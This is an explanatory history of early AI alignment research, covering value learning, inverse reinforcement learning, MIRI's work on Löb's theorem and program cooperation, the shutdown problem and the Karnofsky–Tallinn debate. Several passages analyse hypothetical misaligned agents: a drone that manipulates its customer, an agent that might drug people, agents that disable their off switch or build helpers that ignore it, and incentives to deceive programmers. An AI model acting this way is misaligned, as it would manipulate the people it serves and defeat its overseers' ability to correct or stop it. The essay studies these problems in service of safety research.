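Daniel Dewey also wanted to stop agents from seizing their own reward. In Dewey (2011), *Learning What to Value*, he gave the agent a pool of possible goals and had it learn from evidence which of them were likely to be right. It chooses the action *a* that maximises

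Σ P(h | a) × Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

Here *h* is a possible history of everything the agent does and observes over its lifetime. The first sum runs over these histories, weighted by how likely each one is after action *a*. The second runs over the candidate goals *U*. The agent scores the history by each goal and weights the score by that goal's probability given the history.

*Value learners and wireheading* gives the example of a drone delivering a sandwich. The drone has no information on whether its customer is at home or at work, so it gives equal weight to two goals, delivery to the home and delivery to the office. Suppose a delivery scores 1 under the goal it meets and 0 under the other, and looking up the customer's location subtracts 0.1 from the score.

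| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fly straight to the home | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 | 0.5 |
| Look up the location, then deliver there | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.9 |

The drone looks up the location only because Dewey's formula uses the probabilities that the goals will have at the end of the history. If the drone used its present even weights instead, either destination would be worth 0.5, and the look-up would only reduce that to 0.4. It would therefore skip the look-up and choose a destination at random.

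This feature also creates the main danger. Suppose the office is farther away, so a delivery there is worth only 0.6. Looking up the location is now worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. Suppose also that, for the same 0.1, the drone could talk the customer into saying "I'm at home", and that its designers had told it to treat such a statement as proof. The drone would then be certain that it should deliver to the home and would expect 0.9, so it would manipulate the customer rather than find out the true location.

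In *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), Armstrong of FHI studied agents that interfere with their own learning in this way. One remedy is to enforce a rule from ordinary probability theory, that the beliefs an agent expects to hold after learning something must average out to its current belief. Before an honest look-up, the drone expects to become certain of "home" half the time and certain of "work" the other half, so its average belief in "home" stays at 0.5. If it pressures the customer, it always becomes certain of "home", and the average jumps to 1. An agent bound by this rule would give no weight to an answer it had extracted, and the plan would then be worth only 0.4. Armstrong concluded that the problem can be solved completely for agents that hold probabilities over goals, but nobody yet knew how to build general agents of that kind.

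It would be worse if the agent changed what people really want, because the evidence about their wishes would then be accurate. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems, says that Dewey's kind of agent makes wireheading disappear where many other fixes had failed, but warns that such an agent might drug people to make its job easier.

Dewey's formula also leaves the hardest part to the designer, who has to supply P(U | h), the rule for how evidence bears on human values. Sotala doubted that anyone could write this rule yet, because there was no satisfactory definition of human values. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* argued that the usual idea of a preference was not enough, and tried to base a definition on how the brain learns from reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) put Dewey's suggestion, along with two of Bostrom's,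 among those that were "speculative or vague".

Few people were working on value learning. *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) also concluded that machines have to learn values, and that a reward signal should only get the learning started. But *Superintelligence 21*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, recommended Dewey's six-page paper as the main thing written on the subject in AI safety.

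### Russell and inverse reinforcement learning

Russell's 2014 call for value alignment had an advantage over all of these proposals because it came with algorithms that already worked on small problems. The algorithms were for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a programmer supplies the reward and the machine learns how to behave. Russell proposed the inverse method in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it in 2000.

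To see how it works, take the function Q(s, a) from DeepMind's Atari program, which estimates future reward, and compute it for a candidate reward *R*. If a person chose action *a\** in situation *s*, then for every other action *a* the candidate has to satisfy

Q_R(s, a*) ≥ Q_R(s, a)

A reward can explain a person's behavior only if the person could not have earned more of it by acting differently. Many rewards pass this test, including a reward of zero for everything, which makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell therefore looked for simple rewards that made the person's choices clearly better than the alternatives. They recovered sensible rewards in small simulations, including one of a car that has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Ng and other colleagues later used a related method to teach a model helicopter aerobatics from an expert pilot's flights.

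Russell thought the machine could be a domestic robot or anything more advanced. Such a robot might watch its owner make coffee in the morning and learn that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. Researchers could measure progress well before superintelligence existed by checking whether the robot had learned the right thing.

A serious difficulty for the method is that people don't always act in their own interest. A man who keeps missing his train may want to miss it, or he may be bad at getting up. Both explanations fit his behaviour equally well unless the machine also has information about the kinds of mistakes people make. A better search through possible rewards will not remove the ambiguity, just as more computing power would not have determined which kind of smile Hibbard's machine should value.

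Russell was still optimistic. In 2015 he argued that books and films record a vast amount of human behavior and how others react to it, and that companies would have a strong commercial reason to get this right, since nobody would buy another robot if their first one cooked the family cat. These are reasons to expect plenty of data and effort, but they don't show how to tell which actions reflect what people want and which are mistakes.

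Researchers are still pursuing the approach. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts both classical inverse reinforcement learning and a version that learns from comparisons between options. Its method is for agents that act primarily on their values, which people do not always do.

### Goertzel's case for building first

Goertzel, the Singularity Institute's former director of research, did not think anyone could work out the right design in advance. In a blog post of October 2010, he attacked what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", the belief that building advanced AI without a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. He objected that nobody had set out a rigorous argument for such a high probability, though he did not deny the risk.

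He recommended building AI with roughly the abilities of a small child, teaching it, and studying how its character developed. Researchers could then base a theory of machine ethics on what they observed. Progress would mean building working systems and collecting data about them. The plan makes sense only if early systems improve slowly enough for people to learn from one before the next becomes dangerous.

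In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel argued that proving a machine friendly might be impossible, because a proof would require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics and a formal definition of friendliness, which is harder to give than it looks. His alternatives included keeping people closely involved in the early stages of self-improvement and building advanced AI sooner. He reasoned that the same ideas would develop more slowly on the computers of the day than on the faster ones of ten years later.

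The institute's side worried that researchers could learn little from a childlike system, since it might behave well because it was too weak to do anything else. Murphy's program had also seemed sound until it played *Tetris*. Goertzel could reply that Murphy learned about the fault by running the program. Neither side could settle the question with evidence from OpenCog, which by 2015 had not produced a system with anything like a child's general abilities.

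### Machine ethics

Machine ethicists worked on a more immediate problem. *Moral Machines* (2009), by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, argued that trains, weapons and financial software were already making choices with moral consequences and would soon make more of them without a human watching. A designer can program in an ethical theory, which is the top-down approach, or let the machine learn from cases, which is the bottom-up approach. Wallach and Allen expected that a good system would need both.

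Work in this field could be tested. Michael and Susan Anderson, a computer scientist and a philosopher, gave a program medical dilemmas that ethicists had judged, and it worked out a principle for weighing a patient's welfare against the patient's right to refuse treatment. In 2010 they put the principle into a small robot that reminds people to take their medicine and decides when to accept a refusal and when to tell a doctor. This counts as progress by Wallach and Allen's standard, because the robot's decisions can be compared with those of the experts.

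People worried about superintelligence thought such methods would fail in a much more powerful machine. Yudkowsky's argument about values missing from a list applies to any ethical theory short enough to program. Hibbard argued in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* that laws are always ambiguous and need a judge. Laws offer no protection if the machine is the judge, and human judges would be unable to keep up with the cases. Wallach and Allen could accept most of this, because they were not offering a plan for superintelligence, and a hospital buying a robot now needs some standard for it.

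### Strategy first at FHI

At FHI, Bostrom thought it was too early to commit to one design. In *Superintelligence* he discussed many designs, including value learning and CEV, but the closing chapter gives priority to strategic analysis and to building a community of capable people who take the problem seriously. He was especially interested in what he called crucial considerations, which are arguments that could show that an apparently good plan is harmful. For example, a discovery that makes AI easier to control might also make it easier to build, so that AI arrives before the rest of the safety work is ready.

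The work compares possible kinds of AI, so it does not depend on any particular one. A researcher would ask which technologies should come first, whether faster computers would be good or bad, and how competition would affect developers' caution. The researcher would make progress by finding an argument that changes the answer to one of these questions.

Researchers can't use experiments to find errors in strategic work, and a long chain of plausible arguments can lead to almost any conclusion. Strategic work also doesn't produce a design, so someone would still have to do the technical work, possibly with less time left. Bostrom argued that effort in the wrong direction can be worse than none, and that the field had so few people that their choice of what to work on mattered a great deal. FHI did some technical work, such as Armstrong's on value learning, without waiting for complete answers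 to the strategic questions.

### Where the proposals disagreed

These researchers agreed on more than their disputes suggest. Omohundro (2008) had argued that a machine with goals will resist being switched off and gather resources unless its designers take special precautions, and Goertzel treated this as something to plan for. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defended a version of the claim that a highly intelligent machine can have almost any goal. Muehlhauser began the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012) with a list of statements that Goertzel and another AGI researcher, Pei Wang, had already accepted.

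Some disputes about method came from disagreements about the problem itself. Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagreed about how quickly an early AI would improve. If Yudkowsky had expected slow improvement, he would have had much less reason to object to building one and studying it, so evidence about the speed of improvement could have brought them closer. By contrast, Dewey and Hibbard agreed by 2012 that an agent should not pursue its own reward signal and differed only over what it should pursue instead. They could have compared their designs on the same toy problems, but neither paper contains such a test.

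| Proposal | Assumption about the problem | Assumption about the method |
|---|---|---|
| *Creating Friendly AI* | A self-improving AI may soon be beyond anyone's power to restrain | Designers should work out a correctable goal system before they build it |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The same, and no programmer can list human values correctly | The AI should work out what people would want on reflection |
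| Hibbard's plan of 2001, revised in 2004 | A very intelligent machine will classify people and happiness as humans do | Human happiness should serve as the machine's reward |
| Hibbard's model-based agents | An agent that values its observations will deceive itself | Designers should define the goal in terms of a learned model of the world |
| Dewey's value learning | An agent that values its reward will seize the reward | The agent should be uncertain about its goal and learn it from evidence |
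| Russell's value alignment | Incomplete objectives cause harm in household robots as well as in superintelligence | Machines should infer what people want from what they do |
| Goertzel's early systems | Early AI will develop slowly enough for people to study and correct it | Theory should follow from experience with working systems |
| Wallach and Allen's machine ethics | Machines of limited ability already make choices that matter morally | Designers should combine ethical rules with learning from cases |
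| FHI's strategic research | Well-meant technical work could make the outcome worse | Researchers should find out which work helps before committing to a design |

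## Theorems: the mathematical research programme of 2012 to 2014

Most proposals for making advanced AI safe were essays or untested designs, so people could argue for years about whether they would work. From early 2013 MIRI concentrated on parts of the problem that it could state precisely enough to prove results about.

### Why MIRI chose mathematics

In its strategy for 2013, MIRI divided the open problems of Friendly AI into "math problems", which people could already state clearly, such as how a machine that rewrites itself can trust its new version, and "philosophy problems", which were still too confusing to state clearly, such as how to extrapolate human values. MIRI hoped that people would eventually turn all the philosophy problems into mathematics, as Claude Shannon had done with the concept of information.

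Muehlhauser developed this picture in November 2013 in MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*. Philosophers had argued for centuries about how people can learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that people can sometimes infer causes from data without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software that does this in seconds. Muehlhauser thought each part of Friendly AI was somewhere on the same path.

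Muehlhauser warned that people are much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics than at turning mathematics into engineering, because they tend to leave something out. His example was Solomonoff induction, a formal method of prediction that considers every explanation a computer could run and gives more weight to simpler ones. Some sophisticated thinkers had called it a complete theory of learning from experience, but he thought it fell short for subtle reasons. He feared that a similar mistake in the first self-improving AI could be fatal.

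MIRI also had practical reasons to focus on mathematics. Few people could do good work on strategy or philosophy, so it was hard to get more of it by spending money. Strategic papers depended on assumptions about AI that other academics often rejected, while a mathematician could understand a well-stated problem quickly. When MIRI posted a draft of the result from its first workshop, the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers commented within hours. MIRI expected further small workshops to cost only about $5,000 each and wanted to use them to learn how to produce this kind of research before hiring anyone.

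Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser gave slightly different reasons for the research when they met Karnofsky in October 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's transcript. Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI should find people who could work out the theory and then do it. Muehlhauser agreed that nobody else would make technical progress, but he also expected technical problems to attract exceptionally able people who would then think about strategy. He thought some strategic questions, such as how much harder it is to build a safe AI than an unsafe one, could only be answered by people trying to build a safe one.

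### Löb's theorem and the successor problem

A formal system is a set of axioms with exact rules for deriving theorems from them. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can describe its own proofs, because a number can stand for each proof. The system can therefore reason about the statement "This system proves P".

Suppose S is a consistent system of this kind. It seems natural for S to accept that whatever it proves is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that it can accept this about a statement P only when it has no need to:

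If S proves "if S proves P, then P", then S proves P.

For example, let P be "0 = 1". If S could prove that any proof of 0 = 1 would be correct, it would also prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent. This is why S cannot prove its own consistency, a result Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931.

Löb's argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if S proves L, then P", and assume that S proves "if S proves P, then P".

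1. Suppose S proves L. Then S can also prove that it does so, by checking the proof.
2. L says that if S proves L, then P. S can combine this with the result of step 1 to prove P.
3. S can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if S proves L, then S proves P".
4. By assumption, S also proves "if S proves P, then P". It therefore proves "if S proves L, then P".
5. That sentence is L, so S has proved L, and it can prove that it has done so.
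6. From steps 4 and 5, S proves P.

The argument also applies outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief in game theory, computer science and philosophy become inconsistent in the same way once they allow such self-referring sentences.

In June 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff published a draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, which applied the theorem to self-improving machines. "Tiling" means that an agent passes on its important properties to the agents it builds, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

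In a hypothetical example, an agent A runs a reactor and takes an action only if it can prove in system S that the action is safe. A is considering whether to hand control of the reactor to B, a more intelligent agent that follows the same rule and uses the same system.

1. A has to prove in S that everything B does will be safe.
2. A can prove that B will take an action *b* only if S proves "*b* is safe".
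3. To conclude that *b* really is safe, A needs the statement "if S proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, S proves this statement only if it also proves "*b* is safe".
5. A would therefore have to establish separately that each action B might take is safe.

A cannot do this if B is more intelligent, because A would need to know in advance what B would do in every situation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the "Vingean principle", after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. A therefore cannot approve B, even though B is exactly as careful as A. The same problem arises if B is A after a change to its code.

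Adding to S an axiom that everything it proves is true, including what it proves using that axiom, makes S inconsistent by Löb's theorem, so it could prove that any action was safe. Designers can instead build a tower of systems, in which S₁ is S₀ plus the axiom that everything S₀ proves is true, S₂ is S₁ plus the same axiom about S₁, and so on. An agent that uses S₂ can approve a successor that uses S₁, which can approve one that uses S₀. But each successor has a weaker logic than the agent that built it, and the one that uses S₀ cannot approve a successor that also uses S₀.

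Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways round this problem. The mathematician Nik Weaver replied to them in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), where he described two of their constructions. In both, each agent in an endless sequence can justify activating the next, and no agent's logic falls below a set strength. He explained that delegation is harder than justifying a single action because the first agent has to vouch for every judgement the second might make. When a machine rewrites itself, one response is to limit which parts of its code it may change.

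Most real machines act on probabilities rather than proofs. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason this way, but he did not prove that such agents would preserve their properties. Demski and colleagues sketched some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

MIRI's researchers thought the problem would be harder to escape. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), a later edition of MIRI's December 2014 agenda, reports that many of the same obstacles returned in early logics of probability. Both views may be right, because an agent can use probabilities without any formal theory of its own reasoning, and the paradoxes return only when it has one.

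### Probabilities about probabilities

Christiano had hoped that probabilities would solve the successor problem, and he brought this idea to MIRI's first workshop in November 2012. The idea also bears on an older problem, which the logician Alfred Tarski described in the 1930s. "This sentence is false" is true if it is false and false if it is true. Tarski proved that a consistent formal language rich enough to describe its own sentences cannot define truth for them, because it could then express this paradox.

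Logicians usually respond by using a hierarchy of languages, each of which defines truth for the one below, or by allowing some sentences to be neither true nor false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) objects that the second approach leaves many useful sentences about the language itself undefined, not only the paradoxical ones.

In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász instead used a function P that assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P. These probabilities must be consistent with one another. For example, the probability of φ must equal the probability of "φ and ψ" plus the probability of "φ and not ψ".

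Ideally, such a system would know its own probabilities exactly. For any fractions *a* and *b*, it would satisfy

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P("φ") < b) = 1

The left side means that the probability the system gives to φ lies in the stated range. The right side means that the system is certain that it does. Soares explained in *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* why no system can satisfy this condition. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than 1". If the system gives G a probability below 1, it is certain that it does so. That makes it certain of G, so the probability of G is 1, which is a contradiction. If the system gives G a probability of 1, it is certain that the probability is below 1. By the condition, the probability is then below 1, which is also a contradiction.

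The solution kept only half of the condition. If a probability lies strictly between two fractions *a* and *b*, the system must be certain that it does. But when the system is certain that a probability lies strictly between *a* and *b*, the real value may be exactly *a* or *b*. Now let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than 0.3".

| Probability the system gives G | What it is certain of | Result |
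|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | G is true | It should give G a probability of 1, a contradiction |
| Above 0.3 | G is false | It should give G a probability of 0, a contradiction |
| Exactly 0.3 | The probability is within any chosen margin of 0.3 | No contradiction |

The system can be certain that the probability lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but not that it is exactly 0.3. It gives a 30% chance that the value is very slightly below 0.3.

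To show that such a system exists, the group considered every coherent way of assigning probabilities and, for each one, the set of assignments that give probability 1 to the right facts about it. A fixed-point theorem, from the same family of results that economists use to prove that games have equilibria, shows that at least one assignment belongs to its own set. The proof does not show how to compute the probabilities, and no real machine could store them all, since every theorem must have probability 1, even if nobody has found a proof.

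Another limit matters more for self-improvement. The system satisfies the weaker condition but cannot be certain that it does so in general, because that certainty would lead to a contradiction. An agent considering a successor with the same design would want this kind of certainty. When the draft came out, Yudkowsky wrote that the group still had to find a computable version and show how a self-modifying agent would use it.

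He also said that the four participants spent the week proving that one version after another of Christiano's idea failed, and reached a promising version the day after the workshop was supposed to end. Readers could check the result in a way that nobody could have checked coherent extrapolated volition. After the group published the draft, a LessWrong reader noticed that the main theorem, as printed, covered only sentences that did not mention P, which made it trivial. The proof covered the larger set, and the group had only left a symbol out of the statement.

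### Programs that cooperate

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A player gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 2.

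In the 1980s Douglas Hofstadter argued that two players who reason in the same way should both cooperate, since they will reach the same decision. Moshe Tennenholtz made part of this precise in 2004 by replacing the players with computer programs that can read each other's source code. A program can then safely cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against everything else. But two such programs would defect against each other even if they differed only in the name of a variable.

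Patrick LaVictoire and other participants in MIRI's workshops published a more flexible method in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program FairBot looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Each FairBot cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will, so it is not obvious what two of them will do. Löb's theorem gives the answer. Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".

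1. Suppose arithmetic proves P. Then each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Each FairBot therefore cooperates, which makes P true.
3. Arithmetic can follow this reasoning about the two programs, so it proves "if arithmetic proves P, then P".
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves P. Each FairBot finds a proof and cooperates.

The theorem that prevents a proof-based agent from approving its successor therefore allows two programs to cooperate. The two FairBots don't need the same code, because the argument depends only on the rule they follow. As long as arithmetic proves nothing false, a FairBot also never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

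FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, even though it would score more by defecting. The group therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. It uses a slightly stronger system for the second proof. The table gives the score of the program named in each row.

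| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The group also wrote a Haskell program that computes how such agents play against one another. This was unusual for MIRI's research, and Muehlhauser cited the work as an example of an idea that had gone from philosophy to mathematics and a little way into engineering.

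The theorem still assumes that the players have unlimited time to search for proofs and can read their opponents' code, which real opponents may hide. Soares and Fallenstein also asked how an agent should reason about another agent that makes the same choice as it does only 98% of the time, a case the theorem does not cover.

### The shutdown problem

The results on successors and cooperation are about how an agent reasons. MIRI also needed a way to correct an agent whose goal was wrong. In *Corrigibility*, presented at a workshop in January 2015, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong wanted an agent that would shut down when someone pressed a button, but would have no reason to prevent or cause the press.

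A simple design has the agent score outcomes by its normal goal if nobody presses the shutdown button, and by how well it shuts down if someone does. The size of the scores is hard to set. Suppose that finishing the work earns the agent 10 points, there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button, and tampering with the button loses it 1 point.

| Action | Score if shutdown is worth 1 | Score if shutdown is worth 20 | Score with utility indifference |
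|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5.5 | 15 | 10 |
| Disable the button | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button itself | 0 | 19 | 9 |

If shutting down is worth little to the agent, it does best by disabling the shutdown button, and if shutting down is worth a lot, the agent presses the button itself. Designers could look for a value in between, but the right value would change whenever the agent's prospects changed.

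Armstrong's method, utility indifference, adds a payment to the shutdown score that makes up the difference. For each first action *a*, the payment is

f(a) = (normal score expected after *a* if nobody presses) − (shutdown score expected after *a* if someone presses)

After any given action, the agent then expects the same total whether or not someone presses the button. In the example, it expects 10 points if it leaves the button alone, so it has no reason to give up points to tamper with it. The compensation is already fixed when someone presses the button, so after that the agent can improve its score only by shutting down properly.

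The method leaves several problems open. The agent has no reason to keep the button working. If protecting the wires reduced its score by 0.1 points, it would expect 9.9 points with protection and 10 without, so it would leave them unprotected. It also has no reason to make sure that the machines it builds obey the button. Suppose it could build a helper that ignored the button and raised the value of finished work from 10 to 12. The points added after a button press would rise to match, so the agent would expect 12 points whether or not anyone pressed the button, and it would build the helper. After someone pressed the button, the agent would stop but the helper might carry on.

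In general, the added utility cancels any loss the agent's first action would cause if someone pressed the button. The agent therefore plans as though nobody will press it, and may fail to prepare for a safe shutdown. Soares and Fallenstein called the method a partial solution.

They also rejected two alternatives. An agent uncertain about human values might accept some corrections, but it would still resist changes to a faulty method of learning about those values. An agent penalised for deception would have a reason to look for ways to deceive its programmers that did not meet their definition of deception. They wanted an agent with no incentive to deceive its programmers.

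### The agenda of December 2014

MIRI's technical agenda combined these problems into a single plan. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that researchers could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and that would help with alignment in particular. They also wanted problems that people could not safely leave to an AI. For example, an AI that had a reason to deceive its programmers could not be trusted to design a system that prevented deception. They considered program verification crucial but left it out because an active research community was already working on it.

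| Topic | Main question | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How can an agent learn about a world that it is part of? | Solomonoff induction, which puts the learner outside the world |
| Decision theory | How can an agent work out what would happen if it did something it will not in fact do? | Updateless decision theory and program cooperation |
| Logical uncertainty | How can an agent assign probabilities to facts that it could work out but has not? | Ways of giving probabilities to logical sentences |
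| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a more intelligent successor? | The successor problem and its partial solutions |
| Error tolerance | How can programmers correct an agent that could stop them? | The shutdown problem and utility indifference |
| Value specification | How can an agent learn what its operators want? | Inverse reinforcement learning |

The first four topics are all part of the challenge of building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given. Soares and Fallenstein said this challenge had the most questions that people could work on at the time.

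Their examples show how basic some of these questions were. Suppose a machine's goal is to make as much diamond as possible, and its programmers define diamond by its arrangement of atoms. If the machine later adopts a theory of physics that describes the world without atoms, it has to work out what in the new theory corresponds to diamond. To illustrate logical uncertainty, they described a complicated device in a box that drops a ball through one of two chutes. A reasoner may know every part of the device and still not have worked out which chute the ball will come out of. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner who knows all the parts also knows where the ball will come out.

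Some results were negative. Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined a desirable way to assign starting probabilities to logical sentences, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in a report for MIRI that no computer could even approximate it. The agenda proposed looking instead for assignments that a computer could approximate.

On value specification, Soares and Fallenstein noted that examples of happy people fit more than one rule about what to value, much the same problem Yudkowsky had illustrated with smiley faces. They suggested studying how a machine could notice where its examples were ambiguous and ask its operators what they meant.

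Soares and Fallenstein, who did not expect anyone to build their ideal agents directly, compared their research to early work on computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position does not determine a player's next move. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that examines every possible continuation of a game. No computer could do this, but the idea of searching a tree of moves let programmers design practical programs and explain why they worked.

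The programme's researchers accepted that some of their topics looked more like general AI research than safety research, and that progress on them might make intelligent machines easier to build. They thought this progress would help even more with building aligned machines.

### What a proof about an idealised agent establishes

A proof shows that a conclusion holds for every system that meets its assumptions. Löb's theorem rules out a class of designs, however well they are engineered. An existence proof, such as the one for probabilistic reflection, shows that a goal is possible but may not help anyone achieve it.

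Hibbard's proof about self-modification showed only that an agent had some optimal plan that did not involve changing itself, and another plan that did might have been just as good. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defined agents for which every optimal plan essentially avoids self-modification. This result gives designers more assurance, though only about agents that meet the definition.

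No proof can establish that a real machine meets the assumptions. The reactor agent could prove that an action was safe according to its model of the reactor, but the model might be wrong. Hibbard similarly argued in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that a logical proof about the world, unlike one in pure mathematics, is no more dependable than a statistical calculation. Both rely on the agent's beliefs about the world, which depend on the probabilities it starts with and on the reliability of its memory.

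Soares and Fallenstein distinguished between understanding exactly what problem a system should solve and understanding why a particular system will solve it. They thought researchers could study the first straight away but would have to wait for working systems to study the second. They did not claim to be able to certify a real AI.

Developers of self-improving programs now rely on tests. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes recent coding agents that edit their own code. The search for better versions favours those that score higher on software engineering benchmarks, on the assumption that they will also lead to better versions later. Such a system can improve without any proof, so Löb's theorem does not prevent self-improvement in general. But nothing guarantees that a change that raises the system's score will preserve everything its developers care about,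 which was the problem Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted to solve.

### The merits of the programme and its convenience

MIRI's researchers argued that mathematics was the right way to work on AI alignment. It was also convenient for them, because it required no laboratory and suited short meetings. There is some evidence that each reason influenced their choice.

The argument for the mathematical research began with the limits of testing. Soares and Fallenstein cited a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the parts that seemed relevant would not have revealed this solution.

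In the 2013 transcript from Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky said he trusted statistical tests to cover new cases of the same kind as those already tested. But he argued that a superintelligence would face conditions no earlier test had covered, and that a single bad change to its own code could permanently alter its goals. He and Muehlhauser still expected to use statistical tests alongside proofs, as engineers do for a Mars probe.

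These are better reasons to want a theory than to want this particular one. In the same conversation, Muehlhauser said the easiest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". A theory of agents that reason clearly about themselves would be of limited use for such a system. Yudkowsky accepted this because he did not think anyone could add safety to a finished system of that kind, and he was counting on a project that would take safety seriously from the start. Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, then a biophysics researcher at Stanford, doubted that this was necessary.

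MIRI's stated reasons for choosing mathematics in 2013 included practical ones: low cost, the ease of finding people and the interest of academics. The agenda also included only problems that offered a chance of immediate progress, which favoured questions that a few people could discuss at a whiteboard. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that a more intuitive list might have given more space to constraining AI systems and to value learning.

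But convenience cannot explain the whole programme. According to MIRI's review of its 2013 research, Yudkowsky worked with Herreshoff on Löb's obstacle in the summer of 2009, more than three years before the first of these workshops, and had already found one of the methods in the tiling paper. He was a full-time researcher, so he didn't need problems that would fit into a week. MIRI also complained when mathematicians drifted towards neighbouring problems that were of no use for Friendly AI, which it would have had no reason to do if it had only wanted easy mathematics.

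MIRI cared about self-modification and correction on their merits, but it turned to mathematics in 2013, and chose its first problems, partly for convenience. The researchers' skills probably mattered more than their lack of a laboratory. They could have programmed a small simulated world on an ordinary computer and watched an agent learn to disable its off switch, but they treated the shutdown problem as a question about utility functions.

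## Reviews and debates of the time: the dispute over method

MIRI's researchers gave several reasons for preferring theory, and from 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell publicly examined those reasons. GiveWell's readers had been asking about the institute since at least 2010. When Karnofsky interviewed its staff in 2011, he gave little weight to his doubts about its argument because he thought he might have misunderstood the subject. By May 2012, after talking at length with supporters and critics and reading nearly everything they recommended, he thought that his doubts mattered and that nobody at the institute had answered them clearly.

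### The exchange with Jaan Tallinn

Karnofsky worked out his main objection in conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and Skype co-founder who supported the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published an edited transcript of their 10 May 2011 phone call, which Dario Amodei joined, and their emails up to late June.

In a phone call, Karnofsky compared the institute's research to designing Facebook before the internet, or even the computer, existed. Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster at 10% or more, so he felt like a patient with a terminal disease, for whom an early attempt at a cure is better than doing nothing. He knew of two to five research groups that cared about safety, depending on how he counted, and said the world needed many more. Amodei doubted the whole framework because he found "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI such vague concepts that they might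 not apply at all to what people eventually built.

Karnofsky asked why a very intelligent machine could not simply report what it had worked out. By email he sketched a program that he called the "Google Maps AGI". Let D be a fixed body of data, f(a, D) the program's prediction of what action *a* would lead to, and U a score for how well that result suits the user. The program finds the action *a\** for which

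U(f(a*, D)) ≥ U(f(a, D)) for every other action *a*

and displays *a\** with its predicted consequences. It does not carry out the action. Only the prediction function f was beyond the technology of 2011, and Karnofsky imagined people creating it by copying the human method of prediction into better hardware.

Tallinn admitted that he had never considered such a system. The next day he replied that it would be unstable, because anyone could attach a small "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the best action and carried that action out. For example, the master program might query it for the data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. He also suspected that Karnofsky had hidden the hard problems inside f, since a function that predicts well in every field would itself have to be a general AI.

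Karnofsky accepted that the conversion would probably be easy and that the system would be extremely dangerous in the wrong hands. But he thought a greedy owner would ignore research on Friendliness and a well-meaning owner would not need it. Tallinn dropped his assumption that the system was a specialised program that could not write software. Karnofsky, who had questioned whether it could improve its own code, conceded that it might.

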